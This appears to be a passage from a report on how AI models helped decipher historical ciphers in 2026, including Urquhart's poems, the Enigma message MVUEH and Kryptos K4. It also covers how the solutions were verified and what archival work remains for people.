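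The longer poem uses pages instead of paragraphs. Its 285 numbers run through the 284 numbered pages of *The Jewel*, and each picks out a word on its page. When Urquhart needed a G, he usually took the first word on the page that began with G, apparently to save effort. Jaff's post reports this pattern at 231 of the 275 readable positions, or 84%. A false rule would not be expected to produce this pattern, so it supports the solution independently of the poem's meaning.

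The other 44 positions are off by one to three words. According to the model's report, features of the online transcription, such as hyphenated words at the tops of pages, caused these errors. The letters at these positions are weaker evidence for the solution, because a solver who may move up to three words in either direction can choose from seven words.

Vals AI also admits larger gaps. The fourth line has IRSH where the sense requires IRISH. Nine letters in the fifth line, CONERTHTO, make no sense, although eight of them follow Urquhart's habit of taking the first suitable word. From the 159th number on, every number refers to the page before the expected one. The report suggests that Urquhart used a page twice or that the printer repeated a number.

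The page shift gives the solver little freedom, though it looks suspicious. Choosing where to put one shift among 285 numbers takes about 8 bits, which three letters of sensible text are enough to offset, and the shift makes the remaining 127 letters readable. The nine meaningless letters are a bigger problem for the solution, but they do suggest that the model was following the rule, since it could easily have written nine letters that completed the line.

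The objections began in the comments under Schneier's post of 9 September. A reader using the name foo linked to a file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to its web address, the file is a refutation of the Distich solution dated 1 September, the day after Jaff's announcement. The reader added only "Not sure what's going on here", and none of the later commenters explained the file's argument.

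Another reader, KC, quoted an unsourced passage from the Wikipedia article on *Logopandecteision*. According to the passage, an unnamed author had looked at the 1653 book in the British Library and found no cipher after the 32nd paragraph. Jaff had cited an edition printed in Edinburgh in 1834. A third reader suggested that unauthorised early copies might contain dubious additions.

If the numbers first appeared in 1834, they might not be Urquhart's. But the rule would still turn them into a prayer for Charles II, so the missing page casts doubt on the cipher's date and authorship, not its solution. A forger would also have had to hide a royalist prayer so well that nobody found it for 192 years.

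Comments posted over two days on Schneier on Security (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that some copies may have lost their final pages or never had them. On 10 September a commenter signing as kjfriedo wrote that the British Library's copy lacks the Distich but that a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland has it. Kjfriedo had also obtained scans of a 1652 copy of *The Jewel* in Glasgow, in which the pages with the longer poem are an original part of the book. Jaff had already noted that the copy used for the online transcription lacks its last few leaves.

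The commenter then tested the hardest part of the poem against the Glasgow scans. The scans produced the same meaningless letters, CONERTHTO, so the online transcription had not caused the problem. The page numbers were continuous, so a missing or repeated page could not explain the shift. The next letters fitted the word THIS, although one of them depended on how to count a word split between two lines. The commenter had not yet checked all 285 numbers.

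These comments are only leads, since kjfriedo used a pseudonym and published no images in the discussion. But they include the shelfmarks of both books, so a librarian could check the comments against the books.

In a comment on 16 September, an anonymous reader tried to explain the nine letters by suggesting that "Conerth" was a spelling of the name of a family prominent at the time. The reader cited no document that used this spelling. A solver with enough freedom to invent spellings can turn many strings of letters into a name.

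The latest contribution is a 7 November comment signed by David Oranchak, who had led the work on Zodiac 340. He had made a video showing how to check both solutions, and he wrote that they "do appear to be correct". However, he had traced the Distich only to the 1834 edition and the longer poem only to a study edition of 1983, and he asked readers for help with the sources.

The decipherments therefore have good support from someone with experience of this sort of claim. Nobody in the discussion has answered Oranchak's question with pictures of the original pages, though kjfriedo's two copies would answer it if the descriptions are right. The nine letters still have no accepted reading.

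### The Enigma key and the missing logs

The solution to MVUEH is the easiest of the three to confirm. A German Army Enigma could have about 10²³ different settings, so a message needs roughly 24 letters before only one setting is likely to give sensible German. MVUEH has 82 letters. The shortest unbroken message from 1941 has only 20, so a fluent solution to it could be wrong unless other evidence, such as a known key from the same day, supported it.

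Weierud wrote that it was "immediately clear" that Leffen had sent him the correct key and plaintext. A wrong key might reproduce a guessed phrase, or crib, by chance, but it would not also decrypt the rest of the message. Astra's crib, the place name Rosenow written twice, accounts for only 14 letters. The same settings turned the remaining letters into German, and the result almost matched the neighbouring message, SIPVX.

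MVUEH needed the machine's wheels in the order 2, 5, 3, whereas the day's normal messages and SIPVX all used 5, 1, 2. The readable German is much stronger evidence for the solution than the unexpected wheel order is against it, because an Enigma key with one wheel out of place gives gibberish.

How Astra reached the solution is less certain. Its logs contain correct references to two archive files, RS 3-3/20a and RS 3-3/63b. These references do not appear on Weierud's website, and he could not trace their source. He also could not identify a private collection mentioned in the logs.

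A reader of Schneier's blog, Michael Donnelly, asked why the logs did not settle the matter. Weierud replied on 22 September that only Leffen had all of them.

According to the log entry that Weierud published, the model had inspected catalogue records but had not been able to see the relevant scans, so it may have copied the file references from the catalogue. The full logs would be better evidence, because an AI model's notes about its own work can be wrong.

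The missing logs matter because the collections Weierud's team found in the archives in July included messages in ordinary German as well as in cipher. If Astra had found the plaintext of MVUEH there, the key would still be right, as anyone with the key and an Enigma simulator can check, but the break would be a much smaller achievement. Weierud doubts that the files mattered, but his statement that Astra worked alone depends on Leffen's account and on logs he had not seen in full.

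## What is left for human codebreakers and historians to do?

AI solved most of the ciphers on Satoshi Tomokiyo's list in about a month, but he told AFP that "some tough problems" remained and might stay unsolved for years. According to The Straits Times, he said this was because less related material exists to help AI with them. The solutions of autumn 2026 often depended on a partial key, a similar message or a printed book. Codebreakers were already looking for more material of this kind before the new models arrived.

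### What is still unsolved

AFP did not name the ciphers left on Tomokiyo's list, so someone may have solved a few that were open a year ago. The table shows when a source last described each example as unsolved.

| Cipher | Length | Main difficulty | Last reported unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voynich manuscript, 15th century | A whole book | Unknown script, which may have no meaning | March 2026 |
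| Le Tellier's letter to a general, 1657 | About 200 signs | Many kinds of sign in a short text | October 2025 |
| Armstrong's letter to Madison, 1808 | Not given | Not in the code of his other letters | October 2025 |
| Seven Enigma messages, 1941 | Mostly short | Little text to test a key on | September 2026 |
| Kryptos K4, 1990 | 97 letters | Unknown method, perhaps with mistakes | June 2026 |

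The letter from Michel Le Tellier, the French war minister, shows why related material matters. In the transcription Tomokiyo posted on Cryptiana, the enciphered passage has about 200 signs of nearly 100 kinds, so each kind occurs about twice on average, compared with more than eight times in the letter to Marmont. If each kind of sign could stand for any of a thousand letters and words, as in the estimate for Marmont's letter, a solver would need roughly 300 signs, more than the passage contains, before only one key was likely to fit.

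Some of Le Tellier's other ciphers assign their numbers in a regular way. Tomokiyo thought there might be "some chance" of a solution if this one does too, because a solver who identified a few signs could then predict others. A second letter written in the same cipher would also help.

John Armstrong's letter to James Madison has graphic symbols scattered among its numbers, and codebreakers are unsure even what kind of writing they are. Tomokiyo asked his readers whether the symbols were shorthand or a substitution cipher.

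AI has solved at least three entries on Klaus Schmeh's list of the top 50, published by ScienceBlogs: Urquhart's poems, a Nazi spy's messages and the bottle post from near Kaliningrad. It has also solved one message in a fourth entry, the German radio messages of 1918. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *List of ciphertexts* still listed the Voynich manuscript and four cryptograms by Henry Debosnys, a convicted murderer who died in 1883, as unsolved. That copy predates the autumn, but a confirmed solution to the Voynich manuscript would have been big news.

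The same Wikipedia list describes the Rohonc Codex as unsolved, although Benedek Láng finds Tokai and Király's solution persuasive. Specialists have to agree on a solution to a text like this before anyone can take it off a list of unsolved texts.

Better codebreaking may never solve some of the entries. The Shugborough inscription, on an 18th-century English monument, has ten letters, the same number as the soldier's note that could mean either MEET AT NOON or KEEP UP ANNA, so a model could probably suggest many readings that fit. A letter or diary explaining the inscription would settle its meaning, if one exists.

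The number of unbroken Enigma messages is uncertain. Actu Alt Plus's *Enigma : le message qui résistait depuis 2005* (2026) put it at twelve on 23 September, but four days later Begeek reported Frode Weierud's count of seven. The twelve may be the 14 messages on the July list minus the two that AI had broken. Nobody appears to have published a later count.

The well-known puzzles are only a small part of what remains. La Nación's *La IA al rescate de la historia* (2026), a BBC Mundo article from August, describes a team of cryptologists and linguists using AI on thousands of enciphered documents. Most such documents will never be famous, and someone has to find them before a person or a model can try to read them.

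### Kryptos K4 and the scraps of paper

Jim Sanborn's sculpture Kryptos, which has stood at the CIA's headquarters since 1990, carries four enciphered passages known as K1 to K4. A team at the US National Security Agency solved the first three in 1992, and a CIA analyst solved them by hand in 1998, but neither agency announced its solutions. The public learned of them only after Jim Gillogly, a computer scientist, announced his own in 1999, according to Scientific American's *How the World’s Most Famous Code Was Cracked*.

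K4 has 97 letters, and Sanborn has released 24 letters of its plaintext as clues: BERLIN CLOCK and EAST NORTHEAST. That much known plaintext would normally be a great help, but codebreakers also need to know what kind of cipher to test it on, and Sanborn has not revealed that. Richard Bean, who made a video about K4, suspected that Sanborn had made mistakes in enciphering it and that it was "not a fair challenge". Tomokiyo thought Bean seemed to be right. If so, even the correct method might not produce a clean text.

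Geby Jaff steered Claude Fable 5.1 away from K4 because so many people had already worked on it. Jaff thought it might be "a little too hard and convoluted for current models" and did not expect Fable to solve it in a reasonable time, but left it open as a future experiment.

Jaff was looking for a neglected problem, and K4 had been studied heavily. Choosing a neglected puzzle improved the model's chances, so its success with Urquhart's ciphers is a poor guide to how it would do on a problem that many skilled people have failed to solve.

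Other people did try K4 with AI. Paradigm, a Californian investment firm that had bought Sanborn's archive at auction, wrote in *Project Kryptos* that there had been "an explosion in AI-assisted attempts" by June 2026 and that none had worked. That was before the autumn's solutions, but nobody appears to have announced a confirmed solution to K4 since.

Two journalists, Kobek and Byrne, had already found the plaintext in September 2025 without breaking the cipher. They noticed that the auction listing mentioned "coding charts" in Sanborn's papers at the Smithsonian. Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years* recounts that Byrne photographed the papers, and Kobek later realised that some taped-together scraps among them contained the plaintext. Sanborn had used the scraps to show CIA officials that his messages contained nothing improper, according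 to Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026).

Sanborn confirmed that the text was correct, and the Smithsonian sealed the files for 50 years at his request. Schneier wrote in *Part Four of The Kryptos Sculpture* (2025) that the two who found the text had used "the power of research, not cryptanalysis".

Kryptos enthusiasts disagreed about whether this counted as a solution. Elonka Dunin, who helps run one of the largest enthusiast groups, was relieved that someone might have found the answer, but she told Scientific American, "One thing is to have the words. It's another to have the method." Others called the discovery an "ugly end".

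A historian who wants to know what an ambassador told his king would have less reason to object, because a plaintext from an archive is as useful as one from a codebreaker and may be easier to trust. The method matters to people who want to solve the puzzle or to read other messages in the same cipher.

Paradigm has tried to preserve K4 as a puzzle. Sanborn typed the answer into a computer, which converted it into a code that cannot practically be turned back into the text. Paradigm then wiped the computer, so the company does not know the answer. Anyone can pay a dollar to submit a solution, and the system checks whether it produces the same code.

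Paradigm also set ten practice puzzles, with $1,000 for the first person to solve each. It suggested that attempts with AI may have failed partly because solvers had no way to tell whether their tools were improving. It plans to release K5, another 97-character message that Sanborn wrote at the same time as K4.

### How a second letter gave away Danzay's cipher

Tomokiyo reported on Cryptiana in February 2026 that Sergey Ryabov had solved the enciphered paragraph that Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, wrote in 1574. Ryabov solved it by finding a 1578 letter in the same cipher with the plaintext in its margin. Recipients or clerks often wrote the plaintext on enciphered letters so that others could read them.

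Ryabov's discovery resembles Kobek and Byrne's because in both cases the answer was already on paper. But the marginal text gave Ryabov a key that worked on another letter, while the scraps gave Kobek and Byrne only the plaintext of K4.

Tomokiyo also hopes to use the solution to study how French cipher practice changed, by comparing ciphers from different periods of Danzay's 41 years in his post. He had found one from 1557 to compare with those of the 1570s.

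Tomokiyo's post does not explain how Ryabov found the second letter. A model might have found it too if a library had put it online with a good description, but if it was in an uncatalogued bundle, a person had to open the bundle first.

Much of this work remains to be done, for example at the Spanish state archive in Simancas. One collection there contains 238 ciphers from various periods, and Tomokiyo had heard that nobody had organised or properly labelled them. A 19th-century head of the archive, Claudio Pérez y Gredilla, compiled a study of about 200 ciphers. A Spanish scholar reviewed it favourably in 1894, but it may never have appeared in print. Tomokiyo, writing on Cryptiana, hoped that someone would publish an edition.

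Such an edition could help with letters that codebreakers still cannot read. In April 2026 Tomokiyo compared three unsolved ciphers from Charles V's correspondence with 17 that the scholar Olga Kolosova had reconstructed. He found no match, but he had looked for only a few unusual signs from each and admitted that his search was not thorough. George Lasry's software supplied solutions to two ciphers from 1527, one of which Tomokiyo had already published in 2023. A letter that Charles may have written in 1521 apparently remained unsolved.

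A model could compare the signs in that letter with hundreds of keys and might spot a match that Tomokiyo missed, but it would need pictures or transcriptions of the keys. An archivist who photographed and labelled the Simancas collection could therefore help others solve letters in several countries.

People also have to bring documents to the codebreakers' attention. Alexandre Pillon told Tomokiyo about Le Tellier's letter and had earlier supplied an unsolved one from 1758. The editor of Madison's papers brought Armstrong's letter to Tomokiyo.

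### Will people choose and check while AI solves?

One view is that AI will solve the ciphers while people choose which ones to attempt, check the results and work out what they mean. Carter Church worked in much this way on the letter to Marmont. But models have already done some of the tasks that this view leaves to people. Weierud wrote that GPT-6 Astra behaved "like a very professional cryptanalyst and archive researcher" when it broke the Enigma message MVUEH.

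People seem least needed for choosing which cipher to work on. Jaff and the developer who pointed Astra to the Enigma messages both let the model choose. Jaff reported that Fable also gave up on problems at the right time, and believed that the old obstacle of too little human attention was "seemingly disappearing".

But these models were choosing puzzles they had a good chance of solving. A historian may prefer a harder letter because it could change what we know about a war or a treaty. Breen's proposal for AI research in history likewise begins with problems that experts have identified. Weierud, Tomokiyo and Schmeh had spent years making the lists that models and newcomers could choose from.

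The evidence on finding sources is more mixed. Astra found the partial key to the Marmont letter online and used a ship's log to check the date in the 1918 German radio message. While working on MVUEH, it identified relevant files in the German federal archives but could not see the scans. According to Astra's log, the original image of the received message was still missing and "No correspondence has been sent."

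Fable met a similar obstacle with *The Jewel*, the 1652 book that held the key to Urquhart's longer poem. It searched several online libraries for free images of the original pages and found none. Fable concluded in its report that someone would need a physical copy or a 1983 edition to settle the remaining doubts.

Within ten days of Jaff's announcement, a reader of Schneier on Security had obtained scans with help from a library in Glasgow. A comment in the same discussion argued that "historical cryptanalysis still needs copy-specific provenance and reproducibility", meaning that someone has to establish which copy a solution comes from and whether others can repeat the result.

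In both cases the models had identified roughly what they needed but could not get it. A model with an email account could ask a library for a scan, so that may not remain a human job for long. Someone would still have to fetch the book and photograph its pages, unless the library had already scanned it. Kobek and Byrne's find also depended on a person photographing papers, although a model might have noticed the clue in the auction listing.

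Computers already do part of the checking. An Enigma simulator can confirm a key, and Paradigm's system can confirm a solution to K4, but only because Sanborn was alive to type in the answer. For older texts with gaps or doubtful signs, people still do much of the checking. In November David Oranchak, who had checked the solutions to Urquhart's ciphers, was asking other readers to help him trace the original sources.

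Models can also help to interpret a plaintext. Urquhart's longer poem contains the odd word "sweigh", which Fable traced to a Scots word for controlling power. It also found a dictionary example from about 1600 of the same phrase Urquhart used. A codebreaker might once have asked a specialist in old Scots for this kind of help.

A deciphered message can still be hard to understand. Codebreakers solved the first three parts of Kryptos in the 1990s, but according to Scientific American, nobody fully understands them. Lasry's solutions to the Charles V ciphers still needed a reader who knew Spanish well. Pierrot's team had needed a historian to work out the true date of Charles's 1547 letter. No one has shown that a model would have missed the dating problem, but somebody has to notice such problems and settle them.

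Publishing a solution can now take much less time than getting specialists to assess it. *Napoleon ordered a coded letter that sat unread for 217 years* (Villellas, 2026) still described Church's reading of the letter to Marmont as unreviewed on 15 November, almost two months after he published it. Five signs also remained undecided. More examples would help to settle them, and the best source is probably another letter in the same cipher, if one survives.
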